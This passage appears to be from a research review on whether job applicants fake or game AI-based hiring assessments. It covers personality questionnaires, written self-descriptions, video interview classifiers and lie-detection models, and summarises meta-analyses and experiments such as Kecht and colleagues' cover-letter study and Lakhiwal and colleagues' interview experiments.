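Yang and colleagues offer a rival explanation: people feel less guilty about deceiving a machine. In their data, lower guilt accounted for the greater tendency to deceive, and the pattern was stronger among anxious people. If guilt rather than fear of detection explains the effect, a candidate who is certain that neither a machine nor a human could catch her should still lie more to the machine. But people who expect to get away with a lie may also report less guilt about it, so finding that one of these feelings accounts for the effect doesn't rule out the other.

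Self-reports and interviewers' impressions are both weak measures of deception. Someone who has just exaggerated to an interviewer may not admit it in a questionnaire, and may admit even less if they suspect that the same computer will read their answers. Suen and Hung (2025) also collected the interviewers' impressions, but these are a poor check on the self-reports because the study found that interviewers had difficulty spotting deception, except extensive faking in recorded interviews.

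The studies also differ in how much of the interview the machine takes over. The German students all talked to a recorder, and only the evaluator changed. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya, and Yang and colleagues, replaced the interviewer with AI, which removed the human presence as well as the human judge. In the field study, the AI only assisted, and a notice that a human remained involved weakened the AI assessment effect. So the studies don't flatly contradict one another, but nobody yet knows which of these differences produced the opposite results.

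### The interface and the imagined audience

Small design choices in AI interviews can change how people present themselves. Suen and Hung (2024), in *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, built three interfaces for recorded interviews to test the effects of making an AI seem more tangible, respond more immediately or be more transparent. They compared the honest and deceptive impression management that real job applicants reported across four conditions. The interfaces differed in how they increased or decreased each kind, and one could also reduce anxiety. Whether AI makes people more honest therefore has no single answer, since the same classifier may be used with a talking avatar or a silent recording screen.

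Orji, Roulin and Bangerter tested whether information about the evaluator changes how people behave in an interview. They had 160 people record a mock interview for a job as a portfolio manager at a Swiss company that cared about sustainability. Half saw only the evaluator's name, and the other half saw a LinkedIn profile with photographs, a job title and a shared post about wind turbines. Those who saw the profile reported more honest ingratiation, such as stressing values they shared with the evaluator or the company, which is easier when you know something about the evaluator. They did not report more self-promotion, which requires no such knowledge.

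The participants then watched their own recordings and wrote what they had been thinking during the interview. Those who had seen the profile were less likely to mention faking. Orji suggests that people who can't find an honest way to connect may make up for it with deception. The result is tentative because it rests on what people chose to write down, and the questionnaire covered only honest tactics. No group expected an AI evaluator, but the experiment suggests why a lay belief might have so much influence when the evaluator is an algorithm, which has no profile to study.

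### From self-presentation to a classifier's mistakes

These studies all mainly measured what people claimed about themselves and how much faking they reported or intended. People can present themselves very differently without making a classifier less accurate. An applicant who ranks "logical" above "intuitive" does not change how a model scores her voice. But if she also chooses longer words to sound logical, she may raise her conscientiousness score in a model like the ones Hickman and colleagues trained, even if she never thought about conscientiousness.

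Goergen and colleagues' data could take the question further, because some of their participants described themselves first with no assessor in mind and then, days later, for either an AI or a human. The published analysis compares averages, which rose from 5.39 to 5.87 for people who went from no assessment to the AI. If participants' rank order also changed more between the two descriptions in the AI group than in the human group, that would suggest a loss of validity, at least for questionnaires.

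The shorter answers that Langer and colleagues observed may be the finding that bears most directly on a personality classifier. If a notice about automatic scoring makes everyone talk less, everyone will get a lower extraversion score from a model that, like Hickman and colleagues', gives higher scores to people who say more. If the notice quietens shy people more than outgoing ones, the scores might separate the two groups better. To find out, researchers would have to score the same people with and without the notice, and compare both sets of scores with a measure of extraversion taken when nothing was at stake.

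## Is written text harder to fake than a questionnaire?

Questionnaires are easy to fake, but writing a page that a model will rate as dependable seems harder, because the model may use pronouns, adverbs and other habits that writers rarely notice. *Revival of the Cover Letter?* (Kecht, Kurschilgen and Strobel, 2022) reports the most direct experimental test of this idea. When people had a reason to fake, models based on their writing did better than models based on their questionnaire answers, but no better than chance. Psychologists have studied faking on questionnaires for decades, and their findings help put this result in context.

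### How far people can move a questionnaire score

Researchers usually report faking as d, the rise in the average score divided by the standard deviation. If d = 0.5, the average faker scores higher than about 69% of honest respondents.

The largest effects come from experiments that ask people to fake. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) tabulates the results of a 1999 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones. When the same people answered once honestly and once trying to look good, their scores rose by between 0.47 (agreeableness) and 0.93 (emotional stability), with conscientiousness rising by 0.89.

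Real applicants inflate their scores less than people told to fake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies comparing applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern differed considerably for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job needs.

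Applicants may differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with faking, so it is better to test the same people twice. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, found 20 studies that tested real applicants both when a job or place was at stake and when nothing was. The differences were 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). The differences were larger in studies that tested people as applicants first, possibly because people who answer honestly first remember their answers and feel bound by them.

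Studies like these are hard to run, because few applicants agree to a second test that can't help them. *Whoever You Want Me to Be* (McGee and McGee, 2023) cites one in which only 6% of applicants responded. McGee and McGee therefore recreated the incentive in a laboratory. They had 474 Canadian students fill in a Big Five questionnaire for a flat fee. About a week later, the students read a job advertisement and, without being told to fake, took the questionnaire again, along with an intelligence test. In each group of four, the student who best fitted the advertised job won $25.

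The two sets of scores correlated between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the trait and the advertisement. In McGee and McGee's 2020 version of the paper, the correlation for extraversion was 0.38 when the advertisement asked for an extravert. When people take the same kind of test twice with no incentive, the correlation is between 0.8 and 0.9. At a correlation of 0.38, about 62% of the people in the top half on the honest test would still be in the top half on the second one, compared with 80% to 86% on an ordinary retest. Real applicants' rankings seem to change somewhat less. McGee and McGee report that the correlations in Hu and Connelly's meta-analysis ranged from 0.56 to 0.65.

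Some of the reshuffling was related to intelligence, so the questionnaire was partly testing how well students interpreted the advertisement. When the advertisement was for an extravert, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test scored 0.17 of a standard deviation higher on extraversion. When it was for an introvert, they scored 0.19 lower, and when it gave no hint, intelligence made no difference.

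*Gender and race differences on incentivized personality measures* (2025), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the bonus also eliminated the average differences between men and women. But it opened some new gaps between racial groups, all of which would have put the minority group at a disadvantage in hiring.

The 2020 version describes another group of students, who would lose the bonus if their second answers differed too much from their first. They faked considerably less, and their two sets of scores agreed more closely than in any other group. But an employer meeting an applicant for the first time has no honest answers for comparison.

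### What is left after people fake

Questionnaires keep some predictive value even when people have a reason to fake. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared how well scores predicted outcomes such as managers' ratings of job performance in 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest group and one with a reason to fake. The motivated groups' scores kept between 64% and 72% of the honest groups' validity. The drop appeared among real applicants as well as among people told to fake.

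*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, reports a much bigger loss in matched studies, where validity was 0.27 with little at stake and less than half that, 0.12, with a lot at stake. In unmatched studies, which are more numerous but compare less similar groups, the figures were 0.17 and 0.13. The size of the loss is therefore still uncertain, but both meta-analyses found lower validity when more was at stake.

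Specialists now hold about the same view. In *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), Dunlop, Xia and Anglim conclude from the meta-analyses that faking lowers validity but that questionnaires remain useful for prediction. They add that many methods of preventing faking have practical or statistical drawbacks.

### Forced choice

The best-studied of these methods is the forced-choice questionnaire, which makes people choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm in a crisis". They can't agree with every flattering statement, as they can on an ordinary questionnaire.

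Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, limited their meta-analysis to studies that used matched forced-choice and rating-scale tests. Faking raised scores by 0.75 on rating scales and 0.41 on forced-choice tests. For traits that were desirable in the situation, it raised them by 0.99 and 0.61. When people faked, forced-choice scores were also more valid than rating-scale scores. This is good evidence that the forced-choice format helps, though 0.61 is still a large shift. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* likewise found that people could still alter their scores on a forced-choice test of those traits.

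Martínez and Salgado's meta-analysis is broader, with 82 samples, but it compares formats across different studies. The table shows the gap in scores between real applicants and people with less at stake. The forced-choice column covers quasi-ipsative tests, in which a higher score on one trait doesn't necessarily mean a lower score on another.

| | Rating scales | Forced choice (quasi-ipsative) |
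|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | -0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | -0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Forced choice reduces faking on four of the traits but makes almost no difference for conscientiousness, the trait hiring managers value most in the surveys that McGee and McGee cite. One or two huge samples probably account for much of the conscientiousness result, since its nine forced-choice samples contain 93,840 people, while the eight for extraversion contain only 6,866.

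Averages across traits can also be misleading. In a fully ipsative test, every point for one trait comes at the expense of another, so the average rise in points across all the traits must be zero, however much people fake. When researchers asked people to fake such tests, conscientiousness rose by 1.08 and extraversion by 0.87, while agreeableness fell by 0.49. Those figures come from only 366 people, but the rise of 1.08 is larger than any Viswesvaran and Ones found for rating scales.

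Cao and Drasgow's *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) gave a lower estimate of the inflation of conscientiousness, 0.23. Martínez and Salgado object that more than 120,000 of its participants came from a single study, whose supposedly honest group probably also thought their answers counted. If both groups were faking, the difference between them would be small in any format.

### A cover letter with ten euros at stake

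Kecht and colleagues asked whether writing reveals people's personality when a questionnaire no longer does. They studied cooperativeness and used people's behavior as the ground truth.

They measured it with a public goods game, a standard tool of experimental economics. Each of four players gets 20 points and decides how many to put into a joint project. Every point in the project pays 0.4 points to each player, including the one who contributed it. A player who contributes g points earns

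20 - g + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players)

If all four players contribute all 20 points, each earns 32, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute fully earns 44. Each point contributed leaves the giver 0.6 points worse off and gives the group as a whole 1.6, so a high contribution is a fair sign that someone will help a team even when they lose by it. The researchers counted people as cooperative if they contributed more than the baseline group's median.

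The 400 participants, mostly students, played the game online in the summer of 2020. They then learned that three more "personality tests" would follow. A randomly chosen quarter also learned that a committee would use those tests to pick the most cooperative 40% of participants, who would each get a €10 bonus. Everyone then wrote a self-description of about 3,000 characters, roughly a one-page cover letter, and filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Finally, they played the game again.

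After excluding ten people who broke the rules for the writing task and 94 who weren't native German speakers, the researchers analysed data from 296 people, 217 in the baseline group and 79 in the incentive group.

The incentive raised contributions. Before anyone knew about the bonus, the two groups contributed about the same, an average of 9.06 points in the baseline group and 8.66 in the incentive group. In the second game, the baseline group averaged 9.00 and the incentive group 13.27. People gave up points to look cooperative, so conduct is good ground truth only if it was recorded when nobody had a reason to make a good impression.

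To turn the writing into cues, the researchers used the program LIWC, which measures the share of words in each of 97 categories, such as family or anxiety. They kept nine categories that correlated with contributions in the first game, and four of the ten questionnaire items. On each set of cues, they trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, using only data from the baseline group. They then applied the models to the incentive group. The table shows the range of MCCs. An MCC of 0 means no relation between predicted and actual cooperativeness.

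| | Baseline group | Incentive group |
|---|---|---|
| Six models using word categories | 0.07 to 0.24 | -0.08 to 0.14 |
| Six models using Big Five items | 0.05 to 0.26 | -0.35 to -0.10 |

In the incentive group, the text version of every kind of model did better than the questionnaire version, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the six pairs. The claim that text is harder to fake is based on this result. But the text models did better only because the questionnaire models did worse than random guessing, and no text model did significantly better than guessing. The best text model labelled 50 of the 79 people correctly, whereas labelling everyone uncooperative would have got 54 right.

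### Why the questionnaire went below zero

The worst questionnaire model labelled 48 people in the incentive group cooperative and 31 uncooperative. Only nine of the 48 (19%) had been cooperative in the first game, compared with 16 of the 31 (52%).

This could happen if uncooperative people exaggerated more than cooperative ones, because even a little faking of that kind can reverse a weak correlation. That would fit the experiment well, since people who kept most of their points in the first game had more to hide.

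The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. On the items the models used, the incentive group's answers did not differ significantly from the baseline group's. All six questionnaire models also used the same four answers from the same 79 people, of whom only 25 were cooperative, so their results are far from independent. With 79 people, an MCC has a margin of error of about ±0.22. The worst result, -0.35, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mildest, -0.10, could easily be.

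The result also differs from the rest of the literature. In the 80 pairs of samples that Speer, Delacruz and colleagues analysed, questionnaires kept about two-thirds of their validity when people had a reason to fake. Kecht and colleagues' questionnaire had only two items for each trait and none written to measure cooperativeness. A longer or forced-choice questionnaire might have done better than the text.

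### Did the text models ever work?

The text models may have had no real accuracy even without faking, so faking may not explain the fall in their highest score from 0.24 to 0.14.

The problem is how the researchers chose the nine word categories. They tested all 97 for a correlation with contributions and kept those that were significant at the 10% level. If no category was related to cooperativeness, about ten would pass by chance, and nine did. The nine are also an odd collection. Cooperative people used more words about health, religion and anxiety, more adverbs, more words like "they", and fewer full stops. No correlation was stronger than 0.154.

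The researchers apparently chose the cues using data from all 217 people in the baseline group, since the correlations and p-values they report fit a sample of that size. They then split the group into parts for training and testing (cross-validation). The test was not independent, because data from the people in each test portion had already been used to choose the cues.

The effect can be large. The nine categories had an average absolute correlation of about 0.13 with contributions. If all nine correlations were due to chance in this sample of 217 people, a rough calculation suggests that a model combining the categories would still show an MCC of around 0.2 in this kind of cross-validation. That is close to the scores of the two best text models, 0.21 and 0.24. The calculation assumes that the categories are unrelated to one another.

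The cues were chosen without data from the incentive group, so that group provided the first fair test of the text models, which did no better than chance. This result could mean that faking ruined the models or that they had never worked. Testing them on a second honest group, whose data were also not used to choose the cues, would have distinguished between these explanations.

The questionnaire models have the same flaw, but probably to a lesser degree. Four of ten items passed, when one would be expected by chance, and the strongest, "sympathetic, warm", correlated 0.22 with contributions. Earlier studies had also linked agreeableness to cooperation. So the questionnaire probably carried some information about people who answered honestly, while the text may have carried none. Faking can't remove information from a score that has none. If faking reversed the questionnaire's correlation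 with contributions, the text score would predict them better even with no information.

This experiment also differs from real use of a classifier because the participants expected a committee to read their work. They knew they were being assessed and why, but not that software would count their words, and people present themselves differently when they expect an AI to judge them. The participants also wrote before chatbots that could write the text for them were widely available.

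### Can a model tell that someone had a reason to fake?

Kecht and colleagues also trained a model to predict which group a text came from. They fine-tuned a German version of BERT, a language model that processes words in context, on four-fifths of the self-descriptions at a time.

On the remaining fifth, the model almost never mistook a baseline text for an incentive text (specificity between 0.98 and 1.00). But it identified only one to five of the roughly 16 incentive texts in each test portion (sensitivity between 0.06 and 0.31). Overall it did significantly better than guessing, with MCCs between 0.22 and 0.44 after two rounds of training.

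So the bonus did leave some trace in at least some people's writing. The researchers suggest using the detector first to send each text to one of two models, one for people with an incentive to fake and one for people without. In hiring, though, every applicant has that incentive, so detecting it would not help tell applicants apart. An employer would want to know who exaggerated, and the experiment has no label for that. Some people in the incentive group may have written exactly what they would have written without the bonus.

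### What people say and how they say it

Kecht and colleagues draw on research on lying to argue that applicants can change what they say in a cover letter but find it much harder to change how they say it. In one study they cite, a model that used such linguistic cues correctly classified 67% of liars and truth-tellers.

Their own experiment is a poor test of the theory, because most of its nine cues are about content. A writer can choose whether to mention health, religion, anxiety or sadness. Only the adverbs, the full stops and the use of "they" are clearly about style.

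Research on anonymous writing offers a better test of whether people can control their style. Stylometry identifies authors from habits such as word length, punctuation and the use of common words like "of" and "but". For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked 57 people to defeat it, none of them professional writers or familiar with stylometry. Participants supplied samples of their ordinary writing, then wrote one short passage trying to hide their style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. When they tried to hide their style, the software's accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. Their imitations fooled it up to 67% of the time, depending on the method.

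These results seem to show that people can change how they write, but the passages also differed from the earlier samples in subject. Software that has learned someone's habits from college essays might fail to recognise their writing in a description of their neighbourhood, even if they aren't disguising their style. Wang, Juola and Riddell reproduced the original results in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022), but concluded that the first study had overstated the effect because it had no control group.

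Even with that correction, people seem to have more control over their style than the theory implies, at least when someone asks them to use it. But faking a personality differs from hiding your identity, which you can do by changing your style in any direction. To look conscientious to a model, you have to change the right cues in the right direction. The imitation task is closer to this, but those writers had a novel to copy. An applicant has no such example and may never think about adverbs. People in the Kenyan phone experiment guessed badly when the formula was secret, and I expect guesses about word counts to be no better.

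So applicants who don't know about style cues may be fairly unlikely to fake them, but more because they don't know what to change than because they can't write differently. Faking would become more likely if applicants learned which cues a model used.

### Claims that cost something to make

An application also contains claims about what a person has done, such as internships and volunteering. Kurschilgen's university, UniDistance Suisse, describes a companion study of these prosocial signals. In a survey experiment, an internship at a company with a clear social mission made professional recruiters see applicants as more prosocial and raised the applicants' chances of an interview. In a laboratory experiment, such signals predicted how cooperative people were, even when people used them strategically and nobody could check them.

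The last finding is surprising, since a volunteering job that nobody can verify is easy to invent. Perhaps many people are willing to emphasise a real internship but not to make one up. The project's summary gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the signals predict cooperation any better than a faked questionnaire.

### Models that read for meaning

Older systems count words, while newer ones use large language models to score traits from open answers. The newer systems could be easier to fool in one respect. A program that counts words registers "I have never missed a deadline" as a few entries in its categories, but a language model can interpret it as a claim to be conscientious. If the model takes that claim at face value, writing the sentence is about as easy as ticking a box on a questionnaire. But a good reader might notice that an applicant claims to be reliable without describing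 anything a reliable person would have done.

Direct evidence on this is scarce. A co-author of a study of personality scores from a chatbot told Medical Xpress (2023) that researchers needed to find out whether the method was susceptible to faking. In 2025, Dunlop and colleagues were still calling for research on generative AI in assessment, both as a possible solution to faking and as a tool for it.

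*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* comes closest to testing this. It analysed 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro who completed both an ordinary questionnaire and a chatbot interview that an AI scored for the Big Five. The AI's scores were less susceptible to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, but they didn't significantly predict real-world outcomes. Very noisy scores would produce both results, because noise is unrelated to either social desirability or real-world outcomes. The study also didn't randomly give some participants a reason to fake, so it can't show how far a motivated applicant could move the score.

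Customised models agreed more closely with questionnaires in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, but closer agreement also doesn't show whether written text is harder to fake. If applicants inflated their self-reports, a better model will reproduce the inflation more faithfully.

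## Can interviewees fool automated scoring of video, voice and games?

Applicants have more to manage in an interview than in a cover letter, because software can score their face and voice as well as their words. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues found that candidates who expected an AI to judge their recorded interview admitted to inventing more about themselves than those who expected a human. A commercial personality classifier also rated the group expecting an AI as slightly more agreeable.

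In their first experiment, the researchers had 466 people record an interview for a management job at a company called North Inc. The participants answered two questions, one about a time they had explained something complex and the other about what they would do about a mistake nobody else had noticed. They had 90 seconds to prepare each answer and up to 90 seconds to give it, and could earn a $4 bonus for performing well.

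One group expected a human evaluator and another expected an AI. A third group also expected an AI but read an explanation of how it would judge them. According to the University of Georgia, this group read that the AI would look at facial expressions, keywords and the sentiment of their words, and would rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

After the interview, participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials". The first two columns of the table show how the AI groups' answers differed from the human group's. The last column shows the average score from the personality classifier.

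| Expected evaluator | Invention | Honest self-promotion | Classifier's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 56.8 |
| AI, no explanation | +0.45 | -0.45 | 61.4 |
| AI, with explanation | -0.06 | -0.04 | 56.8 |

The 0.45-point rise in invention is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but both averages were low, at about 1.6 for people who expected a human and 2.0 for people who expected an unexplained AI, so most candidates in both groups admitted to little or no invention. Tripling the bonus to $12 in a follow-up with 291 people made no detectable difference, though $12 is far less than a salary.

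### A higher score for agreeableness

The interview platform's own classifier scored candidates from facial expressions alone. The platform calls the score "affinity" and says it measures politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation, which are all parts of agreeableness. The candidates who expected an unexplained AI gained about 4.5 points, or roughly 0.2 of a standard deviation, which would move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

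This is direct evidence about a personality classifier in commercial use, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The unexplained AI group also scored higher than the group that read the explanation, by almost the same amount. Both comparisons use the same 153 people, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The candidates may not have raised their scores on purpose. They were more stressed than the other groups, and nervous people often smile. A model that treats smiles as a sign of agreeableness could score a nervous smile as highly as a friendly one. Lakhiwal and colleagues used their own software to look for patterns of speech and expression in the videos, and only one of six patterns differed between the groups. It combined happy and sad expressions with large swings in sentiment and a narrow range of topics. This pattern was 0.37 standard deviations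 stronger among candidates who expected an unexplained AI than among those who expected a human. The researchers suggest that candidates may have tried to cover their discomfort, but say they can't tell whether the expressions were voluntary.

The groups did not differ significantly on the pattern consisting mainly of longer answers on more topics. The shorter answers that Langer and colleagues found may therefore depend on the setting. Lakhiwal and colleagues fixed the answering times, which may have limited differences in answer length.

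The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier became less accurate, because nobody measured the candidates' agreeableness independently. If everyone had gained 4.5 points, the ranking within the group would have stayed the same. But if the whole gain came from a quarter of the candidates, they would have gained about 18 points on average, nearly a standard deviation, and many would have overtaken candidates who had changed nothing.

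It isn't clear how accurate the classifier was to begin with. The platform reports correlations above .95, which is hard to believe when the models Hickman and colleagues trained on observers' ratings averaged .41.

*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) compared 121 job applicants' own reports of honest and deceptive tactics with Big Five scores from another face-based model. Applicants who reported inventing more about themselves (deceptive image creation) scored higher on neuroticism and lower on extraversion, a combination few employers would want. Perhaps anxious, quiet people invent more because they have more to make up for, and the model picked up their real traits. The finding needs checking, though, because the paper also says that people low in extraversion tend to avoid deception, which contradicts its own result.

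### What human raters made of the same behaviour

Lakhiwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real job at stake. They paid people $3 to write 200 words about green technology, then invited them to interview for a second job, which paid $50 for two hours' work creating a flyer for a new product. They interviewed 398 people and offered 100 of them the second job.

Candidates who expected to be evaluated by an AI whose criteria were not explained scored 0.42 points higher on invention than those who expected a human. Explaining the criteria reduced this gap by 0.33 points, but had no significant effect when the evaluator was human.

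The researchers then had 398 raters, most of whom had interviewed job candidates, each read one candidate's writing sample, watch that candidate's interview, and judge whether the candidate had exaggerated the ability shown in the sample. Raters suspected more fabrication among candidates who had expected to be assessed by an unexplained AI, and rated their performance 0.41 of a standard deviation lower than that of candidates who had expected a human. The explanation recovered 0.25 of this, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance.

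In these studies, expecting to be assessed by an AI raised people's scores from the software and lowered their ratings from humans. The University of Georgia reports that the AI scored candidates who exaggerated as highly as those who earnestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores.

The human result is weaker evidence of lie detection than it looks. The candidates who expected an unexplained AI were also more stressed, and in the first experiment they did less to promote themselves honestly. Either could make an interview worse, whether or not the rater noticed any lies. The raters also scored the answers for 14 signs of credibility, such as specific details, and the totals correlated only -.13 with how much the candidates said they had made up. The raters had also just read a sample of the candidate's unaided work, which most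 recruiters don't have.

Many employers have a person review the AI's scores before making a decision. Lakhiwal and colleagues tested this by collecting 932 evaluations of the videos from the first experiment, half of them from people who also saw the AI's scores. They found that evaluators who saw the scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgment, even though the scores didn't separate honest from deceptive behaviour. A reviewer who sees the score first is therefore a poor check on it. An employer would probably do better to have the reviewer rate the interview before seeing the score.

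### Why did explaining the criteria help?

The theory of strategic classification predicts that people will game a rule more once they know it, as participants in the Kenyan phone experiment did. But in Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments, candidates fabricated less when they knew more about the assessment.

The two results are compatible because the Kenyan participants saw the exact formula, while the interviewees learned only the general topics. Knowing that a system analyses facial expressions doesn't tell you which expressions to make, but it may reassure you that the assessment is about something recognisable.

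Without an explanation, candidates have to guess. Lakhiwal and colleagues quote a comment made to *Fortune* that students were "trying to become more mechanical" to suit the AI. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2026) warn that such guesses make applicants look more alike because they all stress their analytical side. The candidates in Lakhiwal and colleagues' study seem to have made a wider range of guesses. Lakhiwal told the University of Georgia that they were "throwing the kitchen sink" at the evaluator.

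The invention scores alone can't rule out gaming, since someone who smiles more because the software reads faces hasn't told a fictional story. But the candidates who read the explanation got the same average affinity score as those who expected a human, so if they were performing for the camera, it didn't raise their average score.

A more detailed explanation didn't undo the benefit. The researchers told another 160 people that the algorithm used hundreds of other interviews as a baseline, scored communication skills, body language and personality, and ranked the applicants. They averaged 1.66 for invention, compared with 1.51 among people given the shorter explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

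In a 2008 study by Klehe and colleagues, summarised by Lakhiwal and colleagues, telling applicants what an ordinary structured interview would assess improved both their performance and the interview's validity. This makes sense if some good applicants do badly only because they misunderstand what the interviewer wants.

These results show how people first react to an explanation they read shortly before a single interview, with no time to rehearse or talk to each other about it. An employer that publishes its criteria for years gives coaches and applicants time to work out which answers score well.

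### Are human interviewers any harder to fool?

Research on human interviewers doesn't suggest that they usually punish faking. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) examined how faking affects interview scores and their validity when humans do the rating. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports that interviewees got higher ratings when they were told to act like applicants than when they were told to be honest, and that a 2005 study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues found the same.

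These interviewees raised their ratings, while Lakhiwal and colleagues' candidates lowered theirs, perhaps because the two groups were trying to impress different audiences. Someone who acts like an applicant in front of a person can use everything they know about making a good impression, including honest self-promotion. The candidates who faced an unexplained AI didn't understand what they were trying to impress, and they invented more but promoted their real strengths less. Human raters may have disliked answers meant for an AI.

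Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020), in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews*, conclude that most applicants fake at least a little, but that the effect on interview ratings is mixed. They also found that faking correlates substantially with personality, including conscientiousness and honesty-humility. This correlation matters more for validity than the average rise in ratings does, because faking does the most damage when people low on a trait fake more. A model trained on interviewers' ratings could have the same problem, since it is fitted to give high scores for whatever impressed the interviewers.

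### Models trained on practice interviews

Most personality classifiers learn from people with little at stake, such as students in mock interviews, and then score people who want a job. Stevenor and colleagues tested whether models still work after this change by training them on the words and interviewer ratings from low-stakes interviews, then applying them to high-stakes ones. The models used two kinds of cue: whether particular words appeared, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model (RoBERTa) produces to represent a text's meaning.

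In the first study, with 107 applicants, the models' scores agreed more closely with interviewers' ratings than with applicants' descriptions of themselves or ratings from their references. The scores were also related to applicants' behaviour in the interview, their background and how hireable they seemed in much the same way as the interviewers' ratings were. So the models' scores still roughly matched interviewers' ratings when the stakes rose. But if an applicant had fooled the interviewer, a model that agreed with the interviewer would still count as accurate.

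A second study compared the scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance, which an applicant can't fake during the interview. The correlations were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant. With only 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, and an observed correlation of .30 would be compatible with a true value from -.11 to .62. The study was therefore too small to show whether the models predict performance well or not at all.

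The finding most relevant to faking is that scores for every trait except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke, even though embeddings are supposed to capture meaning. The models also distinguished poorly between traits, as did interviewers' ratings, self-reports and references' ratings. Applicants who scored well on one trait therefore tended to score well on others.

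An applicant who knew this could easily give longer answers, without lying or learning individual cues. But Stevenor and colleagues didn't ask anyone to try this, and the correlation doesn't prove that it would work. Long answers may score higher because they contain more examples of diligence or kindness, and padding might not raise scores as much. An experiment could settle this by asking the same people for short and long answers with the same content. Employers can limit any advantage by fixing the length of answers.

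### Glasses and bookshelves

Some early video systems based their scores partly on things unrelated to an applicant's behaviour. In 2021, reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting tested a commercial system that scored personality from video and found that putting on glasses or changing the background altered the scores.

This can distort a ranking even if nobody is dishonest, since applicants already differ in whether they wear glasses and what furniture is behind them. Once people know about it, it is also an easy way to game the score, because anyone can sit in front of a bookshelf, whereas talking fluently for ten minutes takes some ability. The bookshelf resembles the unread books in Hardt and colleagues' example of school admissions.

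Around the same time, HireVue, a large American vendor of video interviews, announced that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. This probably reduced accuracy only slightly, since Zhang and colleagues' models did nearly as well with text alone. Without the image, glasses and backgrounds can no longer change a score. But not every vendor made the change, as the face-based affinity score in Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiment shows.

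A system that doesn't analyze the face relies more on what the applicant says. Researchers are now testing large language models as interview scorers, including Hickman, whose 2026 paper is listed on Virginia Tech's *Louis Hickman* page. If such a scorer uses only a transcript, a bookshelf can't affect the score, but an applicant can still read out a script, including one written by a chatbot.

### Games

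Some employers assess applicants with games and infer traits from how they play. Players may not know which of their actions count.

People can change how they play a game when its purpose is obvious. Participants in Kecht and colleagues' study gave more in the public goods game once they could win a bonus for seeming cooperative. That was a laboratory game with an obvious purpose and no classifier. A hiring game that measures caution could have the same weakness. In one well-known task, players earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts, so anyone who thinks the employer wants cautious staff can stop pumping early.

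Games that record hundreds of small actions should be harder to fake because players don't know how each action affects their score, just as Kenyan phone users struggled when the formula was secret. Equalture's survey of applicants can't test this, because it didn't show whether the applicants' adjustments moved their scores in the direction they wanted. In games that test memory or reaction speed, applicants can't pretend to be better than they are, but they can practise. An applicant who has played the same game for three other employers has an advantage over someone seeing it for the first time.

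## Can people fool classifiers that detect lies from words?

The candidates in Lakhiwal and colleagues' interview experiments never saw their scores, so they couldn't learn what raised them. In a more direct test, researchers who study lying showed people a classifier's verdict on a written statement, let them rewrite the statement up to ten times, and showed them the new verdict after each attempt. People reversed the verdict about half the time.

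Classifiers that detect lies label statements as true or false and don't measure personality. But they work much like text-based personality classifiers, often using the same word counts, so they help show what happens when someone tries to fool a text classifier.

### How accurate are they when nobody interferes?

Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 models that sort statements into truths and lies (*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, 2026). The models' average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an equal mix of truths and lies, where guessing would give 50%. People who rely on their own judgment usually do little better than guessing.

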